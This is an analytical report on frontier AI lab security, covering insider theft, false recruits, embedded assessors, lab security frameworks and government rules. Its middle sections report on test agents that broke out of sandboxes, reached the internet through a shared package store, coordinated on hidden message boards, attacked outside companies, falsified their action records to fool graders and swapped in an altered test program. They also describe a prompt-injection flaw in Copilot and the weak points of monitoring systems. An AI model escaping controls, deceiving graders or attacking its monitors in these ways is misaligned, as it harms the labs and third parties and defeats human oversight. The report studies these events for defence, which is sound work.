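xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has alleged a much faster theft. In a complaint filed in August 2025, it accused a former engineer of copying confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, a few days before he resigned. He had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said it found the copying in its security logs and confronted him within three weeks of it. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover the material. The complaint gives only xAI's side.

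If xAI's account is right, its logs revealed the loss of the files, but too late to prevent it. An employer can sue a former engineer for the return of its documents, but it can't make anyone forget what they have read, and a court order has little force against a buyer in another country.

### False recruits

Someone who wants access to a lab can also apply for a job there. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced that North Korean workers using stolen or invented identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Most seem to want the salary, which helps fund the North Korean state, but some also take data. The department said one participant in the scheme had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

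There is good evidence that AI has made it easier to place an operative in a job. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described North Korean operators who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and then do the work. Many could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. In 2024, RAND had treated placing a trained candidate as a method for states and gave criminal groups at most a 20% chance of success, partly because the training takes years, which a group can skip if it can get the expertise from a model.

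Whether a false recruit could succeed at a frontier lab is conjecture. Labs interview candidates for research jobs intensively, often know them through their published work, and expect many of them in the office. A false recruit would have a better chance with the labs' contractors, which hire more people for less specialised remote work. The Discord group reached Mythos Preview partly through a contractor's login. Legal limits on foreign nationals' access would not help much, since a false recruit may use an American's stolen identity.

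### Employees with better tools

A dishonest employee used to be limited to what they had time to read and the knowledge to understand. At three minutes a page, Ding's 2,000 pages would take 100 hours to read. A model could sort them in minutes, pick out the designs a particular buyer would want, and explain the ones outside the thief's field.

The threat of an employee using AI to find and sort valuable research is still mostly inferred. In the 2025 espionage campaign, outsiders used Claude to sort stolen records by intelligence value. Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal agent about rooms rather than research. An employee could plausibly combine the two approaches, and would have legitimate access and be better placed than the spies to notice when the model exaggerated a find. A lab that gives its staff an assistant able to search every internal document may have already built most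 of the tool such an employee would need.

An outsider who hijacks an honest employee's AI assistant can cause the same loss, as the May guidance on agents warned. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes two relevant cases from 2025. In one, researchers at Aim Security found that hidden instructions in an outside email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak internal files and messages. In the other, attackers stole the access tokens of a sales chatbot called Drift and used them to take large volumes of customer data from other companies' systems.

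Researchers found the Copilot flaw, while the Drift thefts were actual attacks. Both assistants were worth attacking because they had standing permission to read other people's data.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange rather than an AI lab. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

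Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element in the theft was the AI tool, which was one of Binance's own. The other steps needed no AI. On this reading, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, and stronger evidence that a company gives attackers a new way in when it connects an AI tool to its systems.

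The Binance case is a good comparison for how an attacker might prepare to steal from a lab. Labs recruit constantly, recruiters often approach their engineers, and labs probably use more internal AI tools than any other kind of company. The case is a weaker comparison for the theft itself, because a cryptocurrency transfer can move billions of dollars with very little data, while a cap on outgoing data could stop someone from copying weights. Stealing a training recipe would be closer to the Binance case because a recipe is small and nobody can take it back once it is stolen.

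### Assessors with a pass to the building

Labs have begun to give some outsiders internal access, even as they try to keep impostors out. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had received access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

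The case for letting outside assessors into AI labs is strong. METR's staff helped work out that the agents in the July attack had misunderstood how their test was scored. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Nobody could have made either discovery just by querying a finished model.

Hurel and colleagues provide a way to compare this gain with the added risk. They use three levels of access and link different kinds of access to the security risks they create. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and received funding from Google, which has its own interest in how much access outsiders get.

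| Access level | What assessors get | What it allows them to do | Main added risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers and basic documentation | Carry out basic checks and find some weaknesses | Bypassing safeguards; collecting answers to train a copy |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal signals, the ability to train the model further, and details of how its developer trained it | Find capabilities that ordinary questions miss | Altering the model's behaviour; learning parts of the training method |
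| AL3, "white-box" | Weights, training data and full development records | Make the most accurate assessment of risk | Stealing the model, or learning enough to build a similar one |

At every level, someone might steal an assessor's login, or a lab might forget to close an account when the work ends. Hurel and colleagues also warn that access that looks harmless can help an intruder reach something more serious.

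Embedded assessors don't fit neatly into one row, because the scheme mainly measures how much of a model someone can see. A person with employee-like access may never access the weights but still read internal plans, sit in meetings and hear why one training method worked and another failed. The most likely loss is therefore what RUSI's paper calls "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough to build a similar model. The paper uses Ding's theft as its example.

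Six outside assessors add little risk if the lab already trusts many people. In Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees, each 98% certain not to leak, there is a 36% chance that nobody leaks. Adding six equally trustworthy assessors lowers that to about 32%. A larger concern is that METR works inside both companies, so a spy who compromised one small non-profit might learn the secrets of two rivals.

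How a lab grants access matters as much as how many people get it. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta could not recall them. An assessor who works on the lab's machines never needs a copy, and the lab can record what they open and can close their account the same day. Embedding assessors can therefore be safer than sending material out, even though embedded assessors see more.

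The tools that assessors bring also affect the risk. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, relied on an AI model to read the transcripts. An assessor's agent needs its own credential and limits, or it will have all of the assessor's access.

With those precautions, the arrangement seems worth the risk. The labs have kept some control over what the public learns from it. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These powers have a legitimate security purpose, but the labs could also use them to hide something embarrassing.

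### Secrecy and the employee who wants to warn someone

The same difficulty arises with a lab's own staff. To protect its methods, a lab tells fewer people about each project, records who opens which document and investigates anyone who copies files. These measures make theft harder, but they also leave fewer people able to notice that something is dangerous and make it riskier for them to tell anyone outside.

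Suppose a researcher at Fenwick believes managers have ignored alarming test results for the unreleased model. She searches for documents outside her own project, saves copies in case somebody deletes them, and writes to a regulator. Until she writes to the regulator, her access logs would look much like a thief's.

Even monitoring software that catches every thief can flag mostly innocent people. If a lab has 3,000 staff, three of them thieves, and its software catches all three but also flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 33 people, about 30 of them innocent. Staff who raise awkward questions may be overrepresented among the innocent people flagged because they read more widely.

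American law already separates the two cases to some extent. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

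Such a channel would reduce the conflict because employees could report to a cleared recipient without exposing a training method to the public. Embedded assessors could be one such recipient, since they can already see some of the relevant records and an employee could tell them where to look without copying anything. But they depend on the lab for continued access and work within a scope agreed with it, so staff may doubt their independence. Employees also need a recipient that the lab does not control, and a written promise that reporting to it will not count as a leak.

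## How the labs have changed their security plans

No lab can guard equally well against thieves, spies, disgruntled employees and runaway AI agents, so each has to choose which ones its security should stop. By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks that based this choice on their models' capabilities, with stronger protection for more dangerous models. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its framework, and Anthropic added its own models to the threats it plans for.

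### What the 2025 frameworks covered

Anthropic was the most specific about attackers. In May 2025, it put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard into effect. The standard aims to protect model weights from criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and states that attack many companies at once with known methods. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, states that target Anthropic in particular, or the roughly ten non-state groups that, by Anthropic's count, have state-like resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

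That count is the weak point because it reflects how many groups could do such expert work at the time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited at least four unknown flaws in a single product in under three weeks. As models with that ability spread, more groups will fall under the exclusion, so the standard will cover fewer attackers even if its wording stays the same.

Google DeepMind borrowed RAND's security levels for its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version recommends level 2 for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, level 3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. By implication, the framework does not recommend protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, even for a model that could automate AI research.

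OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was vaguer. It promised protection against "external and internal adversaries" but did not grade them by skill or budget, or name any as out of scope, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI expected to stop a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or neither.

OpenAI did, however, foresee the danger from models themselves. The framework warned that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It also named OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target of the most capable models. But for models one level below those, it required safeguards against misalignment only before "large-scale internal deployment". The agents that attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI in July were taking a test, and the framework had not required those safeguards for testing.

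Some of the labs also promised to halt development if their protections fell behind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such commitments among the features that these policies share. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI kept its commitment and had to decide how to interpret it six months later.

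### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber capability if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this rating for a coming model, Astra, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led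 tests, it also found new flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The possible rating led OpenAI to put Astra under stricter controls before anyone outside the company could use it. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption and protection of its weights, and monitored every use in which the model could take actions. For release, it trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten different tricks each had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and bans accounts, though none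 of these release safeguards would stop a thief who had copied the weights.

For Critical models, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards and security standards. The company's actual pause was more limited, covering only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

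On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had written the missing standard. The company could reply that the rule did not apply until it had confirmed the rating, and that by then it had the safeguards. But the rules were still unfinished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in late September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A company that writes a standard when it already has a finished model to release has a strong incentive to write one that the model can meet.

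AISI's tests later supported the Critical rating. They don't show whether the safeguards are adequate, because AISI ran the models with the safeguards off.

### The August plan, failure by failure

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, published on 26 August, also set out the company's plan to prevent a repeat. Most of the measures address a particular failure.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
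|---|---|
| Agents with no direct internet access reached it through a shared package store | It is closing indirect paths out of its research clusters as well as direct ones |
| A flaw in one service let agents out of the sandbox | It requires virtual machines around risky code, with separate network barriers at the sandbox and the cluster |
| Agents created connections that may have exposed internal systems to the internet | It is adding controls to stop test runs from changing their own network boundaries |
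| OpenAI had tested the sandbox but missed the flaws that agents found | It is building AI agents to attack its defences regularly |
| The monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests | It requires them for all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
| On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June | Staff must pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false |
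| Shutdown began five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July | It is building tools that find and stop tests anywhere in the company |

The network changes matter most. Banning direct connections does little if agents can control something that is connected, as they did with the package store. The new rules bar high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even through another service. They must get any web material they need from a service that supplies stored copies.

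OpenAI also assumes that any one barrier may fail, so it wants several independent ones. Independence is hard to achieve because barriers often share a component. Suppose Fenwick puts two firewalls between its testing system and its storage servers, and an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through each. If the firewalls are independent, the chance of getting through both is 1%. But if one administrator's account controls both, and the intruder has a 5% chance of stealing it, the chance rises to nearly 6%. OpenAI's package store was one such shared component, and the company has removed it from the research environment.

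The plan gives much less detail about weights. OpenAI promises to tighten access to them. It moved the weights of the research model behind most of the July attack into restricted storage, removed the other copies and began changing the encryption keys. It also plans to watch approved connections for unusually large transfers. It has not announced how many people can copy the weights of its best models, or whether it limits outgoing data as RAND advised, though it may have good security reasons for withholding this. The July attack also tested this part of the plan least, since OpenAI reported no theft of weights.

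Regular testing by AI agents addresses a different weakness, which is that a secure network can become insecure within days. Two engineers may each make a change that is harmless on its own, but the combination opens a gap. Human testers who visit twice a year would probably miss a gap that lasts a few days. Agents can check the same barriers every day, and they search in much the same way as the attackers OpenAI is worried about.

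In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline training environments and the use of the company's strongest models to attack them. The agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. These first results suggest that the company needed this testing. The failures are of the same kinds as in July, and although it is much better that OpenAI found them in its own tests, they are a reason not to treat the August list as a complete fix.

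### Thirty minutes to raise the alarm

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

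With this change, responders would need a clear reason to let hacking like that seen on 27 June continue. At the time, they had no clear reason to stop it because it appeared during a hacking test. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviour that staff must escalate. The list includes attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, either of which would have covered the message board.

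The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, so under the new rule staff should have paused the run by 12:33. Agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets by 14:43. But agents can share credentials in less than half an hour. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server disclosed its credentials at 04:38, and they were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. A notification half an hour after the disclosure would have come too late to keep the credentials from other agents.

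OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had used its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse against agents that behave differently.

Too many false alarms could also make the system less effective. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents a day and the monitors wrongly paged staff for one in a thousand, staff would get 20 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take ten hours, and people who have just dismissed 19 alarms may not check the next one carefully.

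In November, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a staff decision to intervene. If the system goes down, output stops too, so an agent can't keep running by disabling it. But this also means that anyone who can disable the system can halt much of OpenAI's research.

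The 35 seconds start when someone has made the decision. Last summer, most of the delay came before that point. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI did not open a security incident until 5 July, more than five weeks later. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most severe cases without waiting for a person to decide.

The company is also trying to make the monitors less necessary. Many of the July agents had tasks that no model had solved, so the company now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. It also trains them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. In a test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted nearby security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, a model might also have left those systems alone because it recognised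 the test.

### What Anthropic changed in August and September

Anthropic was responding to a different failure. Its models had broken into outside companies from a supplier's test machines, which nobody had realised were connected to the internet. One of its changes was to word prompts so that they forbid models from using the internet, instead of telling them they have no access.

The company generally used to review transcripts only after the tests, but some of its newer monitors can block an action as it happens. These monitors are the most useful of the changes because they don't depend on the model treating the prompt as accurate.

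Anthropic also changed its threat model on 31 August, adding its own models as potential attackers. The 2025 standard had classified attackers by skill and funding. A misaligned model doesn't fit that scale, because it has no funding of its own and already runs on the company's systems.

In early September, Anthropic announced a further measure aimed at customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep what a customer types. Automated monitoring can catch misuse at the time, but if it failed, investigators would have less evidence to examine because of the deletion. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 espionage campaign because it had the attackers' requests, and it could not do that for a customer whose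 requests it had deleted.

The failure at the supplier is harder for one lab to fix. Google and Meta had similar incidents with the same firm, so a correction at Anthropic alone would not have protected them. OpenAI said in August that it would give outside testers a set of recommended security controls for high-risk tests. That addresses the right problem, but a recommendation would not have revealed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its supplier. Catching that kind of mistake requires someone to try to reach the internet from the test machine before the test begins.

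### A standard for the strongest states

The labs' own plans deal mostly with attacks they have already seen, but the SL5 Task Force is preparing for a top-priority operation against a frontier lab by one of the most capable states. Nobody has reported such an attack. The group works within the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and includes more than 50 people from AI labs, data centres, chip suppliers and national security. It published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026 and updated it in June.

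The draft is meant to protect a lab's models, research, and model inputs and outputs from RAND's strongest class of attacker, OC5. It classifies a misaligned model as an insider threat but leaves measures specific to that threat to a later version. The July attacks came a month after the update and were of the kind those measures would cover.

Some of the draft's protections would have helped anyway, because a lab that had isolated its network well enough to stop a state would probably not have let test agents reach the internet through a package store. But isolation only keeps a model from getting out. To stop a model from sabotaging research inside the network, a lab would need other controls, such as checks on the code the model writes.

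The SL5 Task Force aims for American labs to be able to get SL5 protection working three to six months after deciding they need it, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Full SL5 security would slow a lab's daily work, so few labs would adopt it before they had to. The group wants them to do the slow preparation now and leave the final step until the danger is clear. RAND thought some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop, so a lab that had not prepared could not put them in place in six months.

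Even six months may be too long. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model. If a lab waited for that kind of warning before activating SL5, it would have the dangerous model for about five months before the protection was complete. To avoid that, it would have to activate SL5 on the basis of forecasts, or stop and wait for the protection to be ready. The task force thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

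### How secure are the labs now?

Published estimates of the labs' security are few and rough. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that labs could barely defend themselves against amateurs. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. *AI 2027* puts its fictional leading lab at about SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3 with little protection against states. On its undated page, the SL5 Task Force says only that the best current practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5.

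Nobody outside the labs can check these figures. A lab's security level depends on details it would be foolish to publish, such as who can copy the weights and how, and no official body certifies companies against RAND's scale. The figures also predate most of the changes made since July.

The incidents of 2026 are limited evidence of how well labs protect their model weights, which is what RAND's levels measure. Agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and outsiders got into Anthropic's business systems, but nobody reported that either intrusion reached the weights. A lab could protect its weights well even if it protected a test cluster badly. The public also mostly hears about attacks that labs detect and disclose, and a state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

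Embedded assessors may eventually improve this. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they study model alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site in a secure environment. They could therefore check whether the 30-minute rule works in practice. That would be valuable, but it would not show whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe an engineer or tamper with a server. To find that out, a lab would need to have an elite team attempt a theft by such methods and let an outsider publish how far the team got.

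### What security costs in research speed

OpenAI's new monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing the monitors cover. If they covered half of its model use, they would add about 10% overall. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring most internal and external uses, so the share has probably grown since August.

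A two-week pause is a noticeable part of the time between major models, since GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Researchers also lose hours when they have to request access they used to have or move an experiment to a new environment. A lab that accepts these delays while its rivals don't may fall behind, and its precautions would then protect only a less capable model than theirs.

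This objection is serious, but it assumes that nothing would go wrong without the security measures. After July, OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised cluster and shut down an entire family of research models. It also paused many unrelated experiments because they ran in the same environment as the attack. If the company had cut the package store off from the internet in May, when staff first saw agents using it to get out, it would have lost some convenience but probably avoided most of this disruption.

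Closing an unused network path costs almost nothing after the first week, while continuous monitoring costs more with every new model. A small lab like Fenwick would therefore benefit from closing unused paths first.

### Keeping secrets and keeping models honest

Most of these plans focus more on stopping things from getting out than on stopping someone from changing what is inside. Banerjee and Aarne warned about this imbalance, and an example came in July, when an agent replaced a trusted test program in OpenAI's package store with its own version. As far as OpenAI could tell, no system ran the altered program, though this was due more to luck than to planning.

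Some measures help prevent both theft and tampering, because an intruder who can't reach a server can't copy or alter its files. OpenAI's 2025 framework already included approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and the August plan adds stricter filtering of AI-written training data that could teach a model bad behaviour. The plan lists no specific check for backdoors planted by an intruder, although its broader audits of model behaviour might find one.

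The events of July also showed that a security gap can damage a model without any sabotage. The research model went through part of its training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Some agents got better results by using them, and the training reinforced this behavior. Rebuilding the package store did not remove it, and agents soon set up another board when the evaluation resumed.

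A lab that finds such a gap needs to check which models were trained while it was open. OpenAI eventually did this and stopped work on the research model and others derived from it. Every incident plan should include this check, because a file theft is complete once the file is copied, but a corrupted model can later write the code and training data for the next one.

### Defensive AI as a new way in

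OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. An AI defender has to read what attackers write, which can include text meant to mislead it. Some of OpenAI's agents had already tried this in July, printing deceptive output or tampering with their records to convince the automatic grader that they had not cheated. OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. But the agents were trying to fool a grader, and an attacker who knew how the monitors worked could target the monitors directly.

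Agents that test a lab's defences are a more dangerous target. They need access to sensitive systems and permission to attack them, and they gradually build up a list of unfixed weaknesses. An intruder who took over such an agent would get both the list and the access needed to exploit it, and the agent's activity would look like an authorised test. A similar confusion led responders to let the run continue on 27 June after they traced the alert to a hacking test.

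Defensive AI is still worth using despite these risks. Hugging Face detected its intrusion with the help of a language model, and people could not have read tens of thousands of agents' reasoning in time. A monitor needs to be able to read logs and raise an alarm or stop a run, but it should not be able to change files, grant access or switch off another monitor. With these limits, an attacker who fools the monitor can cause a missed alarm or an unnecessary shutdown, but can't use it to reach the weights.

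Testing agents can't be restricted so tightly, because they have to attack systems to test them. A lab can give each agent a credential that expires the same day, keep the list of unfixed weaknesses where the agents can't read it back, and tell on-call staff about every test in advance. If Fenwick's staff then saw an unscheduled attack, they would have no reason to assume it was one of their own tests.

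## What governments require and advise

Most of the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made after the summer's incidents were voluntary, but the law already required some protection. The European Union and California require frontier labs to secure their models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has mostly offered help and advice, as in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). But in June 2026 it also used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

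| Measure | Status | Threats it names | What a lab must do | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Binding; following the code is one way to comply | Outside attackers, insiders, and models that copy themselves out or sabotage work | Protect its most capable models and the facilities that hold them; report serious breaches | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
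| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Insiders and outsiders who take or alter weights; models that evade oversight | Publish a safety and security framework, follow it, and report critical incidents | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster reporting | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
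| Commerce Department order to Anthropic | Binding from 12 to 30 June 2026 | Foreign nationals, including the lab's staff | Get a licence before giving them access to two models | The Commerce Department | Export-control fines and, for wilful breaches, prison |
| NSPM-11 | Voluntary for labs | Theft, including by distillation; insiders, through help with vetting | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Advisory of 8 September 2026 | Advice | Customers who copy a model through its answers | Nothing | Nobody | None |

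### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. By default, these are models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the safety and security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025 supplies much of the definition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

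Under the code, each lab writes a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the lab expects. It therefore has to cover foreign states only if the lab expects them to attack. The code also lists protections, such as encrypting model weights, limiting access to them, and checking the backgrounds of people who could reach them. A lab may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

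The code's list of insider threats includes the models themselves. Signatories must sandbox models to reduce the risk that one copies out its own weights, and must check training data for signs of tampering. The drafters wrote this a year before OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI had already agreed to treat its models as possible insider threats when it left them a route to the internet through the package store.

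The code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, an exemption that looks less sensible after July. It is reasonable for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But an older model can still do damage if the lab uses it as a coding agent with access to sensitive servers. The lab would have to protect its newer models from that agent, but it wouldn't have to protect the agent's own weights.

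The AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix a problem, and impose fines. For a lab with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations, so they probably wouldn't apply to Fenwick. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The framework must also explain how the developer manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The attorney general can sue a company that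 breaks its own framework. The law sets no minimum level of security and requires no outside audit, so a lab can comply by publishing weak commitments and meeting them.

The three laws also differ on when a lab has to report an incident. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which it defines to include the theft of weights and a model copying itself out of the lab. New York will allow 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but it counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy agency quietly copied a model, nobody would be hurt at first, so the lab would have no duty under that provision to tell California.

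California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions during a test designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers this.

SB 53 gives some staff part of what the *Right to Warn* letter asked for. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and can't punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Even if Fenwick were large enough for the law to apply, the researcher who copied test results from another team's project might not hold such a job.

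### Federal offers and proposed laws

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until about early October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. It does not require labs to improve their security. The government may share threat intelligence, take part in mock attacks, help to vet staff and strengthen data centres, and offer technical support similar to what defence contractors get.

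An executive order signed ten days before the Anthropic directive set up federal testing of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. This testing was voluntary too, according to the AP report in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. CISA's guide to insider threats is also only advice.

A lab can still take on federal obligations through its contracts. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft. Labs may have to meet this framework, but only if they want military business.

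Members of Congress have proposed several laws. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in June 2025, would have the NSA write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from foreign theft, but would give the agency no power to enforce it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who report a security weakness that could let someone steal a model. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would impose a penalty of at least $1 million for each day that a developer releases an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme. The bill mainly requires developers to submit to tests rather than to improve security.

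### The order barring foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, the US government dropped the voluntary approach for Anthropic and issued an export-control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

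Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains the legal theory behind applying the export licence requirement to employees. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Once officials decided that access to a model required a licence, the requirement covered a French engineer using it in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris.

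Fear of employees doesn't seem to have prompted the order, even though the theory treats a foreign employee as a possible route to a foreign government. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which is a danger from users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the concern and that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, had revealed only minor, known flaws, and gave nothing that other public models couldn't provide.

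Insurance Journal (2026) linked the order to growing concern in Washington about insider threats at AI companies and the theft of model weights. According to Just Security, officials had considered barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

The order was a weak defence against insiders. In Sella Nevo's example of 50 employees, barring any 20 of them, foreign or American, would raise the chance that nobody leaks from 36% to about 55%. Singling out foreigners helps only if nationality predicts who will leak. Even the export rules for weapons technology don't rely on nationality alone, and let companies look at a person's contacts, travel and financial ties instead. The order also did nothing about AI agents, the kind of insider that attacked OpenAI a month later, because they have no nationality.

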